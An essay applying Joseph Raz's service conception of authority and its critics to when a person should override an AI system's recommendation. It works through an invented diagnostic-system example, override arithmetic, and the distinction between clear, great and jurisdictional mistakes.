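# Clear Mistakes and the Human Override of Authoritative AI Recommendations

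## Why a recommendation can be wrong and still deserve to be followed

AI systems advise people on decisions in medicine, education, business and government, and a person is usually meant to have the final say. That person overrides the system when they decide to act against its recommendation. Overriding is hardest to justify when the system is more accurate than the person, because someone who cannot tell its good recommendations from its bad ones will reject more right answers than wrong ones. Political and legal philosophers have long studied the similar problem of whether people should obey a directive they believe is mistaken when it comes from a body that generally judges better than they do.

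In an invented example, a clinician reads wrist X-rays with the help of a diagnostic system. Over the past year, the system has correctly judged whether a wrist was fractured in 90% of cases, and the clinician, reading alone, has done so in 80%. The system classifies a new X-ray as showing no fracture, but she thinks she can see a thin line across the bone. No colleague is free to give a second opinion, and she has to decide now whether to treat the wrist as broken or send the patient home.

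Her doubt is a reason to think that the system has made a mistake. Its record is a reason to think that she has.

### The service conception of authority

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, gave the most influential account of why someone in her position might do best to defer. *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) sets out his service conception of authority, on which an authority earns its power over people by helping them act on reasons they already have. Raz was replying to Robert Paul Wolff, who had argued in 1970 that a rational person must always act on her own moral assessment, which would mean that nobody should ever do something because an authority ordered it.

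Raz gives the example of two people who have a dispute, say over the price of a repair, and agree to let an arbitrator settle it. The arbitrator ought to weigh the considerations that already applied to the dispute, such as the quality of the work and what the two had agreed beforehand. Once the arbitrator names a sum, the parties ought to accept it without reopening the argument about the quality of the work. A party who promises to pay only if he finds the sum fair has not really accepted arbitration.

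Three theses generalise the example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) sets them out with page references to Raz's book.

According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs and that are relevant to what they do in the circumstances. These reasons are the merits of the decision, meaning the considerations for and against that the authority was meant to settle. A directive that falls short of this standard does not lose its force for that reason alone.

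According to the normal justification thesis, the normal way to establish that someone has authority over a subject is to show that the subject will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her if she accepts the authority's directives as binding and tries to follow them than if she tries to follow those reasons directly. The thesis compares two policies and leaves open who is right in a particular case.

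According to the preemption thesis, a directive excludes and replaces some of the reasons its subject would otherwise have weighed. Raz analysed such a preemptive reason into two parts. One is a reason to do the act, whatever the act is. The other is a second-order reason, a reason about reasons, not to act on certain considerations for or against it. The subject may still think about those considerations and say openly that the authority misjudged them, but she gives up acting on them.

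Preemption has a limited scope. The encyclopedia gives the example of a manager with authority over employees' duties. Her instruction replaces an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but it may not replace the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. Likewise, if the system processed only the image, its output does not replace what the clinician learned by pressing on the patient's wrist, and it has no bearing on whether the patient wants treatment. Her difficulty is that her doubt comes from the image, which the system reads better than she does.

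The service conception also has conditions that a good record cannot meet by itself. Under Raz's independence condition, deciding for oneself is sometimes more important than deciding well. A friend might choose a better present for your mother, but it could still matter more that you choose it yourself. There is also a dispute about what the subject has to know. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, asks whether Raz tacitly relied on a further requirement that the subject reliably believe the authority qualifies. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, treats this requirement as part of the view and criticises the view for it. For the clinician, the requirement means having evidence that the system outperforms her on patients like hers, and that evidence has to come from somewhere other than her own reading of today's image.

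In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, Cyr applies the three theses to algorithmic decision support and finds the dependence thesis the hardest to satisfy. Programmers may code the wrong rule. A model may learn from biased or missing data, pick up a correlation with no causal link behind it, or optimise for something other than what the decision is about. In each case the output does not rest on the reasons that apply to the person concerned. Many of these faults would lower the system's measured accuracy, and the normal justification thesis would then count against following it. Faults that also affect the measurement are more troublesome, because if the "right answers" used to score the system carry the same bias as its training data, the record of 90 in 100 overstates how well it serves anyone.

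### Why mistaken directives can bind

Even if the record is sound, a clinician would have trouble applying the rule "follow the system's recommendation, except when it is wrong."

She has no list of the system's errors, only her own judgment of each image, so in practice the exception becomes "except when I judge it to be wrong". She will judge it to be wrong whenever her reading differs from its output. She therefore follows the system only when it agrees with her, and in every case does what she would have done without it. With this exception, she is right 80 times in 100 and gains nothing from the system's greater accuracy.

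Suppose that the clinician's errors and the system's are statistically independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 72 and both are wrong in 2. They disagree in the remaining 26, and since there are only two possible answers, one of them is right each time. The system is right in 18 of these cases and the clinician in 8. If she always follows the system, she is right in 90 cases. If she overrides it at every disagreement, she gains the 8 but loses the 18, and is right in 80. Independence affects only the number of disagreements. However the errors overlap, the system must be right in ten more of the disagreements than she is, because it is right in ten more cases overall.

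Raz also considered a compromise, in which the subject makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's view some extra weight. Under this policy, the clinician would override only when her own reading still prevailed after the adjustment. If this happens in half of the 26 disagreements, and the strength of her conviction is unrelated to who is right, then on average she overrides wrongly in 9 cases and rightly in 4. Her total is then 85, which is better than 80 but worse than 90. Raz concluded that the subject reaches the authority's level only by letting its judgment replace her own throughout.

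A wrong directive can still bind the clinician. She has no reason to want the system's ten errors, but she accepts them because her only method for removing them, her own reading, would introduce twenty of her own. An arbitrator's award works the same way. If it bound the parties only when correct, they would have to settle the original dispute again to find out whether it bound them. Cyr also lists saved effort among the view's attractions, since someone who follows a directive avoids a full deliberation.

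The argument depends on two assumptions, the first being that the records apply to the case at hand. A system that averages 90 in 100 may still do worse than the clinician on some group of patients, such as young children. On Raz's theory, a person is bound only by those directives that help her conform better to her reasons, so the system would have no authority over the clinician for that group.

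The second assumption is that she cannot tell the 8 disagreements in which she is right from the 18 in which she is wrong. If she could pick out exactly those 8, she would be right in 98 cases of 100, better than she or the AI would do alone. An exception for error is worth having to the extent that she can identify some of the 8 by a sign that is easier to check and more reliable than her own reading of the whole case.

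### Directives and advice

A diagnostic system does not give orders, so a theory of authority may not apply to it. Philosophers distinguish practical authorities, whose directives are reasons for action, from theoretical authorities, whose judgments are reasons for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a doctor's diagnosis as its example of theoretical authority. A system that classifies an X-ray is the same kind of authority. Its output is evidence about a bone, and nobody wrongs the system by disregarding it.

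The philosopher Stephen Darwall turned a similar observation into an objection to Raz. A client who follows her financial adviser's instructions may well invest better than she would alone, which satisfies the normal justification thesis. Yet the adviser has no standing to demand that she comply, and she is not accountable to him if she refuses. Darwall concluded that expertise of this kind does not amount to authority. Raz answered that a power to impose duties differs from a right to be obeyed, and that his thesis concerned only the power. His defenders can add that an adviser's instructions apply only to someone who wants the returns. Darwall seems to be right about the adviser. If a hospital required staff to act on the system's output, the output would take effect as a directive, but the authority behind it would belong to the hospital.

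The override question arises even if the output is only advice. Suppose the clinician and the system have studied the same image, and the system has the better record of reading such images. If she treats its output as one more item to weigh alongside her own impression, she gives that impression more weight than her record supports, and her accuracy falls below the system's, as the arithmetic shows. A reliable adviser thus gives her reason to stop relying on her own weighing of the evidence, although nobody has commanded her to. The two cases still differ, because a party to an arbitration can consistently think the award mistaken and pay it, whereas the clinician cannot consistently believe that the bone is both whole and broken. She can, however, remain in doubt and still act on the output, and an override concerns how she acts.

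### The four outcomes

The recommendation is either right or wrong, and the clinician either follows or overrides it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how experiments measure reliance on AI, calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. The table adds the two kinds of override and the number of cases in each group under two possible policies for the clinician.

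| Recommendation | Response | Outcome | Cases in 100 if she always follows | Cases in 100 if she overrides at every disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | Correct reliance | 90 | 72 |
| Right | Overrides | Under-reliance (harmful override) | 0 | 18 |
| Wrong | Follows | Over-reliance | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong | Overrides | Corrective override, if the replacement is right | 0 | 8 |

The condition in the last row has no effect here because a wrist is either fractured or not, so rejecting a wrong recommendation leaves only the right answer. When there are several possible diagnoses, a clinician can replace a wrong recommendation with another wrong one.

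Automation bias is a tendency to favour an automated system's output over other information, including information that contradicts it, so that a person stops looking for errors or discounts the ones she notices. It is one possible cause of over-reliance, which is an outcome in a particular case. Raees and Papangelis also mention complacency and a belief in the system's superiority as possible causes. For under-reliance, they mention people's confidence in their own ability and "algorithmic aversion", a disposition to regard a system's advice as inferior.

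The distinction matters because over-reliance can occur without any bias. A clinician who has studied both records and decided to follow the system will over-rely in ten cases out of a hundred, and on Raz's argument she has made no mistake in her reasoning. Much of the research applies a stricter standard, under which reliance is "appropriate" only if people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Raees and Papangelis say that accepting every suggestion from a highly accurate system is not appropriate, even where it improves results, because the users are merely complying. This standard is hard to fault as an ideal, since a person who met it would get 98 of the hundred cases right, but it is incomplete as guidance for the clinician. It requires the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and experiments are needed to establish whether people have much of that ability.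 Without it, a clinician who tries to avoid over-reliance by overriding the system at every disagreement corrects 8 of its errors and rejects 18 of its right answers, which is more than two harmful overrides for each corrective one.

So the clinician needs to know whether she can act on the faint line in the image, or whether it is only another case of her reading differing from the system's. Critics of Raz have raised a general version of this problem. Anyone who follows a rule or an authority will meet cases in which following it does harm, and to recognise those cases she seems to need the deliberation that the authority was supposed to spare her. Raz replied that some errors are clear enough to recognise without that deliberation, though he left open whether they form a real exception.

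## Clear, great and jurisdictional mistakes in Raz's theory

Raz discussed the problem of error in a few pages of *The Morality of Freedom*, where he distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. A clear mistake is one that a person can recognise without going through the reasoning behind the decision. A great mistake is far from the right answer or does much harm, whether or not it is easy to see. Raz rejected the view that an authority's directives bind except when they are greatly mistaken, although great mistakes are the ones people most want protection from. He thought that an exception for clear mistakes would be compatible with authority.

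### Why the size of a mistake cannot be the test

Suppose the two parties to the repair dispute agree to be bound by the arbitrator's award unless it is greatly mistaken, and the arbitrator awards £320. To find out whether £320 is far from the right price, a party has to form a view of the right price by weighing the quality of the work and the terms of the original agreement. He has to do this even for good awards, because he cannot know beforehand whether an award is good. The exception therefore makes him reconsider the merits in every case, just as an exception for all mistakes would. Quigley (2023), setting out Raz's reasoning in *Against Deference to Authority*, explains that the party would also need expertise he typically lacks.

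People often know in advance how much harm an error would do, but this does not help them detect one. The clinician knows that sending someone home with a broken wrist is worse than splinting a sound one. But she would still have to read the image to find out whether the system's "no fracture" is wrong, and the system is better at reading it than she is.

Now suppose that the mechanic claimed £400, the customer offered £250, and the award is £32,000. Both parties can see that the award is wrong without considering the quality of the work, since neither suggested that the job was worth more than £400. Raz wrote that establishing that something is clearly wrong "does not require going through the underlying reasoning". Parties who reject only awards like this one don't have to reopen the dispute in other cases, so they keep most of the benefit of arbitration.

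### The long addition

*Challenging Authority*, Hurd's 1991 article attacking Raz's theory, reports Raz's own example of adding thirty numbers. The sum may be only slightly wrong and yet clearly wrong, if it is a whole number although exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction. Or it may be wrong by several thousand because of an error that nobody could find without adding everything up again.

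Suppose, for example, that a bookkeeper adds up thirty invoices for her manager. Twenty-nine are in whole pounds and come to £48,210. The thirtieth is for £36.50. None is for more than £5,000. The correct total is £48,246.50.

If the bookkeeper reports £48,246, she is 50 pence out. Anyone who knows that exactly one invoice ends in pence can see the mistake, because adding £36.50 to whole pounds cannot give a whole number of pounds. If she reports £45,246.50, she is £3,000 out, perhaps because she entered an invoice for £3,475 as £475. No one could see this mistake from the total alone, because it ends in 50 pence, as it should, and is a plausible amount for thirty invoices. The table adds two more wrong totals to complete the scheme.

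| | Small mistake | Great mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | £48,246. Out by 50 pence, and a whole number. | £482,465. Out by £434,218.50, and thirty invoices of at most £5,000 cannot exceed £150,000. |
| **Unclear** | £48,244.50. Out by £2, with no outward sign. | £45,246.50. Out by £3,000, with no outward sign. |

A manager who makes an exception for clear mistakes rejects both totals in the top row at a glance and accepts both in the bottom row. Her policy therefore lets through an error of £3,000. To apply an exception for great mistakes, she would have to catch £45,246.50 as well. She could do that only by adding up the invoices herself every time she received a total, which would make the bookkeeper unnecessary.

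Raz's argument for exempting clear mistakes does not require that they also be great. The exception is acceptable because such mistakes are easy to recognise, and a small mistake can be as easy to recognise as a large one. Quigley distinguishes the two properties, but he also describes Raz as allowing that people might disobey a "truly horrific" command on intuition alone, which could suggest that a mistake has to be large as well as obvious. On that reading, the manager would have to accept £48,246 because it is only 50 pence out.

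The extra condition would also require some of the work that the exception saves. A total of £45,246 is a whole number, so it shows the same sign of error as £48,246, but it is £3,000.50 out. The manager knows that both totals are wrong, but she cannot tell which is greatly wrong without adding up the invoices.

She also doesn't know the right total. She can refuse to use £48,246, but she still has to get a new figure from somewhere. Similarly, a clinician who spots a clear mistake in an AI system's output has a reason not to act on that output, but does not yet have anything to put in its place.

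### Whether clear mistakes bind

Raz discussed clear mistakes in answer to an objection, and his claim was conditional. He argued that even if directives do not bind when they are clearly wrong, an authority can still mediate between people and the reasons that apply to them. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry, in *Second-Order Reasons* (1989), states that Raz declined to say whether legitimate authority is limited in this way.

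Hurd, by contrast, reads Raz as holding that a clear mistake does defeat an authority's legitimacy. In the sentence she quotes, however, Raz denies only that authorities generally lose their power through significant mistakes that are not clear. Someone can hold that a directive remains binding despite such mistakes without holding that a clear mistake makes it void.

Perry nonetheless makes a good case for the exception. He interprets obedience to an authority as a strategy for people who are uncertain what they have most reason to do. If someone is certain that the authority has made a mistake, the strategy ordinarily gives her no reason to follow the directive. She may have other reasons to follow it. If the council has put up a one-way sign that plainly points the wrong way, and every other driver is following it, she would be foolish to drive against them. Perry answers that a person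 who complies for that kind of reason is not treating the directive as authoritative.

The exception is easier to accept for an AI system's output, which is evidence rather than an order. A person who knows that evidence is false has no reason to rely on it, except perhaps when her colleagues are already acting on it and she needs to warn them before changing course.

### How much reasoning it takes to see a clear mistake

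Perry also qualifies Raz's statement that nobody has to go through the underlying reasoning. The manager who rejects £48,246 has to know what the bookkeeper was adding up, and that one of the invoices ended in pence. Perry concludes that recognising a clear mistake takes at least some familiarity with the reasoning, though nobody has to go through all of it. This is compatible with authority, since someone who knows a little about the relevant reasons may do much better by following the authority than by working everything out herself.

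According to Perry, in the central case it is fairly easy to discover that there may be a mistake, and whoever does so can then be fairly certain that the mistake is real. Ease and certainty do not always go together. A lawyer might read an AI-drafted brief without noticing that it cites a nonexistent case, but be certain of it once she searched a database. A nurse might notice at once that a recommended combination of drugs is unusual, but remain unsure whether it is an error.

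Whether a mistake is clear also depends on which surface checks people have, meaning tests of an output that do not repeat the reasoning that produced it. A new surface check can make some great but hidden mistakes clear. For example, bookkeepers have long tested sums by "casting out nines". They replace each number with its remainder after division by nine, add up the remainders, and check that this sum has the same remainder as the reported total. If the manager did this with the thirty invoices in pence, she would discover that £45,246.50 was wrong, because the missing 300,000 pence leaves a remainder of 3. She would not discover an error of £2,700, because 270,000 divides exactly by nine. The check is rather laborious, since she still has to add thirty numbers, although none is greater than 8.

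Hurd finds a more serious difficulty in the addition example. A calculator might work perfectly on short sums and go wrong only on long ones with large figures. Its owner might trust it for years because it would never make a clear mistake. Hurd argues that the absence of clear mistakes can't establish an authority's legitimacy. To find the hidden ones, people have to redo the calculations, which authority was supposed to make unnecessary.

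Hurd is right that the absence of clear mistakes proves little. A clinician who has never seen her diagnostic system make an obvious error has learned almost nothing about how often it misses faint fractures. But the clinician does not have to reread every image herself to find out. A hospital can ask specialists to reread a sample, or compare the system's outputs with later scans, while clinicians keep following the system. Hurd adds that nobody can test an authority for a trial period and then stop testing. That seems correct for AI systems, since a supplier may change the software and a hospital may start using it on different patients. This is a reason to keep sampling, but it does not require the user to weigh the merits of each case.

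### Jurisdictional mistakes

Raz treated jurisdictional mistakes, which are errors about the limits of an authority's power, separately. Most authorities have limited powers, and Hurd quotes his view that mistakes about the factors that set those limits "render their decisions void". Suppose the arbitrator in the repair dispute also orders the customer to pay for an earlier repair that nobody asked him to consider. The customer owes nothing under that part of the award, even if the sum is fair, because the arbitrator had no power to decide it. A decision within his powers can bind the customer even if it is wrong.

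Courts draw the same line when they review the acts of public bodies. In 2006, the director of the UK's Serious Fraud Office dropped a corruption investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia after Saudi threats to end security cooperation. Corner House Research, a campaign group, challenged the decision and won in the lower court, but the House of Lords ruled for the director in 2008. The judges in the House of Lords asked whether the law entitled him to make the decision, not whether they would have made the same one. Raz's theory supports this restraint if the director is better placed than a court to judge such matters, because his decision then replaces the judges' own view of the merits. Raz left open whether judges might still set aside a decision within the director's powers because it was clearly wrong.

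Hurd thinks that limits on jurisdiction do not help the subject. On her reading of Raz, an authority stays within its jurisdiction only if it bases its directives on the reasons that already apply to its subjects. A subject would then have to weigh those reasons, and so reconsider the merits, to find out whether the authority had jurisdiction. This seems to confuse the limits of an authority's power with the dependence thesis, which concerns how an authority should use its power. A directive that fails to reflect those reasons can still bind, and Perry adds only that the authority must have intended it to reflect them. The limits usually depend on separate facts, such as which dispute the parties submitted to the arbitrator.

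Raz said that his account depended on a relatively clear distinction between jurisdictional and other mistakes. Perry replies that courts have struggled to find one, and that they have increasingly based their deference on how certain they are that a public body has erred. He also points out that people can use an exception for clear mistakes to enforce limits on jurisdiction. Conversely, a hospital could use a limit on jurisdiction to deal with clear mistakes, by ruling that its AI system has no authority to recommend any dose above the printed maximum. Staff could then reject such a dose without first deciding whether clearly mistaken recommendations are binding.

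### Grounds that remain open to challenge

Raz also allows that people may sometimes challenge a directive for reasons the directive does not exclude. He mentions emergencies, violations of fundamental human rights and arbitrary action by the authority. In the arbitration example, he also includes the unexpected discovery of important new evidence.

Challenging a decision as arbitrary or on new evidence is different from complaining that the authority weighed the merits badly. The parties can object to an arbitrator's coin toss without knowing the right price, because the arbitrator has not judged the dispute at all. If a receipt turns up showing that the mechanic never bought the part he charged for, they can reopen the award because the arbitrator never saw that receipt. They cannot reopen it merely because they reread the old receipts and formed a different opinion of them.

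For the same reason, the faint line on the X-ray does not count as new evidence. It is part of the image that the system processed, unlike anything the clinician learned by pressing on the wrist. The line does not reveal a clear mistake either, because she has to interpret the image herself to conclude from it that the bone is broken. If the report described a left wrist and the X-ray showed a right one, she could reject the report without assessing the bone.

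Quigley doubts that emergencies and human rights provide usable exceptions. An emergency may be a novel situation for which the law is unprepared. It may also be a dangerous situation with little time to think, but people then have more reason than usual to defer, as passengers do to a flight attendant after a plane crash. Or it may be an error so profound that it destroys the authority's legitimacy, but then somebody first has to recognise the error. Human rights raise the same difficulty. Some violations are obvious, but others depend on whether a use of force was proportionate, which Quigley argues an ordinary soldier is in no position to judge. His argument is convincing for the difficult cases, but it does not apply to the obvious violations, which a soldier can recognise without weighing military benefits against civilian deaths, much as the manager can recognise a total that is too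 large.

### Six AI outputs

The outputs in the next table are invented. The person who receives each output also has the patient's or client's record and ordinary reference material.

| Output | Kind of mistake | How a person could recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| A dose of 4,000 mg a day of a drug with a printed maximum of 40 mg | Clear and great | Compare the dose with the printed maximum |
| A report on the wrong patient | Clear if the names differ; small or great depending on the two patients | Compare the name and date of birth with the record |
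| A discharge summary that gives a stay from 3 to 5 March as three nights | Clear and usually small | Count the nights |
| A legal brief that relies on a court case that does not exist | Clear once someone checks, and probably great | Search for the case |
| A 70% chance of surviving five years, where the evidence supports 55% | Unclear and great | Work out the prognosis again |
| A fracture reading for a child of six, from a system that its makers tested only on adults | Jurisdictional, though the reading may be right | Compare the child's age with the tested range |

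People can recognise the problem in five of these six outputs without redoing the system's work. The exception is the prognosis. Even the patient's death after three years would not show the mistake, since a 70% chance of survival leaves a 30% chance of death. To detect it, a hospital would have to follow many similar patients and find that only about 55 in 100 survived.

The report on the wrong patient may be an excellent reading of somebody else's X-ray. The mistake resembles a jurisdictional one, because the report is about a different person from the one the clinician is treating. Checking the names reveals the mistake only if they differ. If someone filed the wrong image under the right patient's name, the report would look normal and the mistake would not be clear.

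The child's X-ray is different again, because the clinician has not found an error. An AI system has no jurisdiction in the legal sense, but a track record that covers only adults gives her no reason to defer to it when the patient is six. The output might still be correct, and she may have little experience with children herself, so it could be more sensible to find a specialist than to trust her own reading. Age is also an unusually easy limit to check. If the makers tested the system on images from only one type of scanner and did not say so, she could not tell that an image from another type was outside the tested range.

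The dose in the first row is easy to reject because it is a hundred times the maximum. A recommendation of 50 mg would also exceed the maximum, but it might be a deliberate choice for a patient who had stopped responding to 40 mg. Quigley would call this a suspicious case. The clinician could not tell from the printed limit alone whether the dose was a mistake, and would have to look further.

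## Errors that are neither obvious nor hidden

If the clinician is allowed to look further into every output like the 50 mg dose, she could end up reconsidering a large share of the system's recommendations, but if she is not, she will follow some that a few minutes' thought would have shown to be wrong. Raz's critics have attacked the exception for clear mistakes on both counts. Hurd argues that people cannot apply any limit on authority without weighing the merits, so even a narrow exception would lead them to deliberate over the whole question. Quigley argues that the exception is too narrow, and that Raz cannot widen it without giving up preemption.

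### Whether finding the limits reopens the merits

In one of Hurd's examples, a mother orders her son to take his umbrella. The order excludes his embarrassment at carrying it, but presumably not the fact that the umbrella is broken or belongs to someone else. Orders don't list the reasons they exclude, so the son has to work them out himself. On Raz's theory, the excluded reasons are those that would lead him to act wrongly more often if he relied on them. Hurd thinks the son cannot identify these without weighing the reasons for and against taking the umbrella, which the order should have spared him.

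Hurd makes a similar argument about unstated exceptions, which are closer to an override rule. Most people who give a general order would not want anyone to follow it if it would cause an unforeseen disaster. But an order that lapsed whenever the merits were against it would never change what anyone ought to do. If it lapses only sometimes, the subject has to find out when, and Hurd says he would have to weigh the merits to see whether they were overwhelmingly against the order.

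Grant (2017), in *Reason and Authority in Administrative Law*, replies that asking who should settle a question is different from asking how to settle it. He is writing about judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body had jurisdiction and leaves the merits of the case to that body.

People can often make one of these assessments but not the other. A patient who cannot read X-rays can still read a table showing that a diagnostic system was right more often than clinicians on several thousand wrists. The table gives him a good reason to prefer the system's answer, even though he has no idea whether his own wrist is broken. The boy can find his neighbour's name on the umbrella without forming a view about the weather.

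Grant's reply works for limits that depend on separate facts like these, but not for an exception that depends on the weight of the merits themselves, such as "unless the reasons against are overwhelming". Hurd is right about such exceptions, and Raz rejected an exception for great mistakes on much the same ground. The difficult limits depend on a fact about the particular case that bears both on how far to trust the authority and on what the right answer is, as in Quigley's examples.

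### Suspicious directives

Quigley agrees with Raz that some errors are so obvious that people can disobey without deliberating, and that others are so well hidden that obedience is the best policy. But he objects that Raz ignored the wide range in between. A suspicious directive gives a sensible person cause to think or learn more, but does not settle whether she should disobey. Quigley argues that before deciding whether to obey, she should consider everything she can find out about the directive and about the record of the institution that issued it.

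In Quigley's Travel Restriction case, a government responds to a pandemic by dividing its territory into districts and limiting travel between them. Waivers are hard to get and take time, because selfish people would exploit an easier procedure. A woman who accepts the government's authority in such matters has a relative in another district who is seriously ill with a different disease and cannot get proper care. She could help without much burden to herself. If the relative lives a few streets away, just across a boundary, Quigley thinks she may go without much reflection. The government had to draw the line somewhere, and its reasons for drawing it there are very unlikely to settle whether she should make this trip. In another version, she would have to stop at several petrol stations and perhaps spend a night in a hotel. She cannot easily tell how much risk she would impose on others,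 so she ought to think about it before going.

In the Mask Mandate case, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) at first recommended masks during the COVID-19 pandemic only for medical staff and for people who knew or strongly suspected that they had the virus. It also wanted to save masks for medical staff, who would wear them whether or not they were infected. If masks protected uninfected nurses, it was hard to see why they would be useless to everyone else. In March 2020 Zeynep Tufekci, an academic with no medical credentials, criticised the advice in the *New York Times* and suggested that worries about supply explained it better. The CDC changed its position in April. Quigley argues that someone with a weak immune system would have done better to reason for herself than to follow the original advice, and might well have known this. He adds that the episode was not a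 good reason to distrust the agency about vaccines.

Mask Mandate is the more useful case for AI because the sign of error was in the advice itself. Anyone could see that two of the CDC's statements conflicted without knowing any epidemiology, but comparing them did not show which one was wrong. A clinician would be in the same position if the system's report stated "no fracture" and then recommended a plaster cast.

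Travel Restriction is less convincing as a case of error. As Quigley himself says, the policy is not mistaken. The government also foresaw hardship, since it set up a waiver procedure, and it made the procedure slow because too many people would regard their own case as special. The woman may be right about her relative and still be one of thousands who reason the same way. But the case does show that a general rule can fit one person badly for reasons only she knows.

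### Accidental expertise and the knowability of authority

Raz allows for subjects who know more than the authority. In his example, a pharmacologist need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe, though she should defer to it about other things. She can identify drug safety as an exception in advance because her training covers it.

The woman near the boundary has no such training, but she happens to know something that is relevant to one application of one rule. Quigley calls this accidental expertise. Nobody can predict where it will turn up, so it does not define an area over which the authority lacks power.

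Quigley thinks this exposes a conflict between three of Raz's commitments. Authority varies from person to person and subject to subject, depending on who knows better. Within its proper area, it excludes acting on one's own view of the merits. And people must be able to use it when deciding what to do, so they must know which directives bind them (the knowability condition). If accidental expertise can release someone from a directive, she has to consider how good her information is before she knows whether the directive binds her. That requires deliberating about the case, which exclusion was meant to make unnecessary.

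Raz wrote that people should conform to a legitimate authority's directives even when it makes mistakes, so he could insist that suspicious directives still bind. But then some people would knowingly make avoidable errors, and authority was valuable because it helped them avoid errors. Raz later added that a body has authority over an area only if there is no part of the area in which it "can be known to fail" the conditions for authority. Quigley sees two ways to read this. If "known" means known in advance, the addition doesn't help with accidental expertise. If it means known after inquiry, then the subject may deliberate about everything whenever a matter is important and something looks wrong, and preemption covers only trivial cases and cases in which it never occurs to her to think.

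The second reading is less damaging than Quigley suggests. A directive can exclude a person's opinion of the reasons the authority weighed while leaving open reasons it never had, as with the arbitrator's award and the missing receipt. Someone who finds new information has to think about the merits enough to judge whether it is important, but she doesn't have to start over. A clinician who learns that the patient broke the same wrist last year can ask whether an old fracture would explain the output without first interpreting every shadow in the image.

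### Raz's argument against discounting

A person might try to handle suspicious cases with the compromise that Raz rejected, which is to discount her own judgment by treating the authority's case as, for example, 20% stronger than it appears to her. In the passage that Quigley quotes, Raz assumed that she has no other relevant information. Under that assumption, she is no more likely to be right in the disagreements that remain after the discount than in the others, which is why the clinician who tried this got 85 answers in 100 right instead of 90.

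Quigley finds the assumption odd. When someone still disagrees after a discount, it is often because she knows something particular about the case. Suppose the clinician examines the patient's wrist in all 26 disagreements. The examination supports her reading of the image in 6 of the 8 cases where she is right, and in 3 of the 18 where the system is right. If she overrides the system only in those nine cases, she gains 6 correct answers and loses 3, for a total of 93.

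The improvement comes from using the examination to separate the two groups. If it had supported her in 4 of the 8 cases and 9 of the 18, overriding whenever it did would have taken her back to 85, although she would probably have felt surer each time. So Quigley is right that information about a case can defeat Raz's argument, but only some information does, and a person's confidence doesn't reliably indicate which.

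Raz did allow for information showing that an authority is worse than its subject in some area, but Quigley argues that the information may concern a single case and show nothing about the area. He also thinks Raz's argument has an absurd result, since it would apparently have a person defer to an almost infallible authority even if she had God's word that it was making one of its rare mistakes. That objection seems unfair, because God's word would be relevant information, and Raz had assumed that there was none.

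Bias remains a problem, because people who want to disobey may overrate information that favours disobeying. Quigley answers that a bias strong enough to ruin these judgments would also ruin people's judgments about where they are experts, which Raz relies on. This answer is only partly convincing, because a pharmacologist can check her view of her own expertise against the examinations she has passed and years of results, while someone who feels sure about one unusual case has no record of similar cases to check against.

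### How sure a person has to be

Quigley suggests that people should not disobey an authority when they are only 51% sure it is wrong. They might require 75% confidence, or some other figure, depending on the stakes and their own competence. Allowing disobedience only for clear mistakes amounts to requiring certainty from everyone, which he thinks would suit only children, if anyone.

Perry had already worked out a version of this idea in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory* (1989). He says that a person has an epistemic threshold, which is how strongly she must believe that the authority has made a mistake before she should stop deferring. Thresholds range from deferring only when she has no opinion of her own to deferring however certain she is. Raz's clear mistakes set a threshold near the high end, but Perry sees no reason to assume that a high threshold always gives the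 best results. A lower one might do better if the authority is only moderately more reliable than she is and its decisions are sometimes erratic. A lower threshold also takes more time, because she has to scrutinise the authority's reasoning more often and more carefully.

Institutions already work with thresholds of this kind. When Perry was writing, courts in the United States and Canada commonly let a specialist tribunal's decision stand if it was reasonable, even if the judges thought it wrong. He takes "wrong but reasonable" to mean that a judge believes the tribunal has erred but sees a real possibility that she is mistaken herself. Courts could widen or narrow what they counted as reasonable, and they sometimes substituted their own view, usually when they thought themselves better placed than the tribunal. Some university committees that hear tenure appeals overturn a decision only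 if it is manifestly wrong. Perry notes that the threshold may depend on more than accuracy, because a tribunal might be unable to function as an independent body if a court quashed its decisions too often.

A threshold differs from the discount that Raz rejected. Someone who discounts her own view always gives it some weight, whereas someone with a threshold follows the authority completely until she is sure enough, and then doesn't follow it at all. Perry mentions the presumption of innocence as a possible example of discounting, since a court demands stronger evidence before it convicts. In his view, reasons with a threshold should not count as exclusionary reasons in Raz's sense. Exclusionary reasons are useful because people can act on them without examining their justification, but applying a threshold always requires some familiarity with that justification and may require a great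 deal.

The threshold determines when the clinician should stop deferring to the system, but she also needs some signal that picks out the cases worth a closer look. Without one, she has to read every image carefully to judge how confident she is that the system is wrong, and she saves no effort. How sure she must be before she overrides is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how harmful each of the two kinds of error is.

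### A habit that warning signs can interrupt

Quigley's alternative to preemption supplies such a signal. He proposes that people should obey a decent legal system out of habit, by which he means a trainable disposition that works automatically but gives way in unusual circumstances. Borrowing Raz's own standard, he counts a habit as good if relying on it is generally the best way to act on the reasons that apply.

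Quigley explains the interruption with an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A cowboy riding beside a herd that knows its path steers it only when something frightens the cattle. Commuters behave similarly. They don't choose their route each morning or check every street for roadworks, but they think about which way to go if they hear that the usual road is closed. Quigley holds that once something has interrupted a habit, no reasons are excluded. The person considers the whole question and may still decide to obey, either because the worry proved unfounded or because she knows too little to resolve it.

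In practice, following the system out of habit is very close to preemption with a broader exception. Under either approach, a clinician will accept most outputs without reading the image closely, but will stop at a report that contradicts itself. Quigley says that, where a habit of obedience is well established, the two approaches differ only in suspicious cases, and a follower of Raz could reduce this difference by adding suspicious cases to the exceptions.

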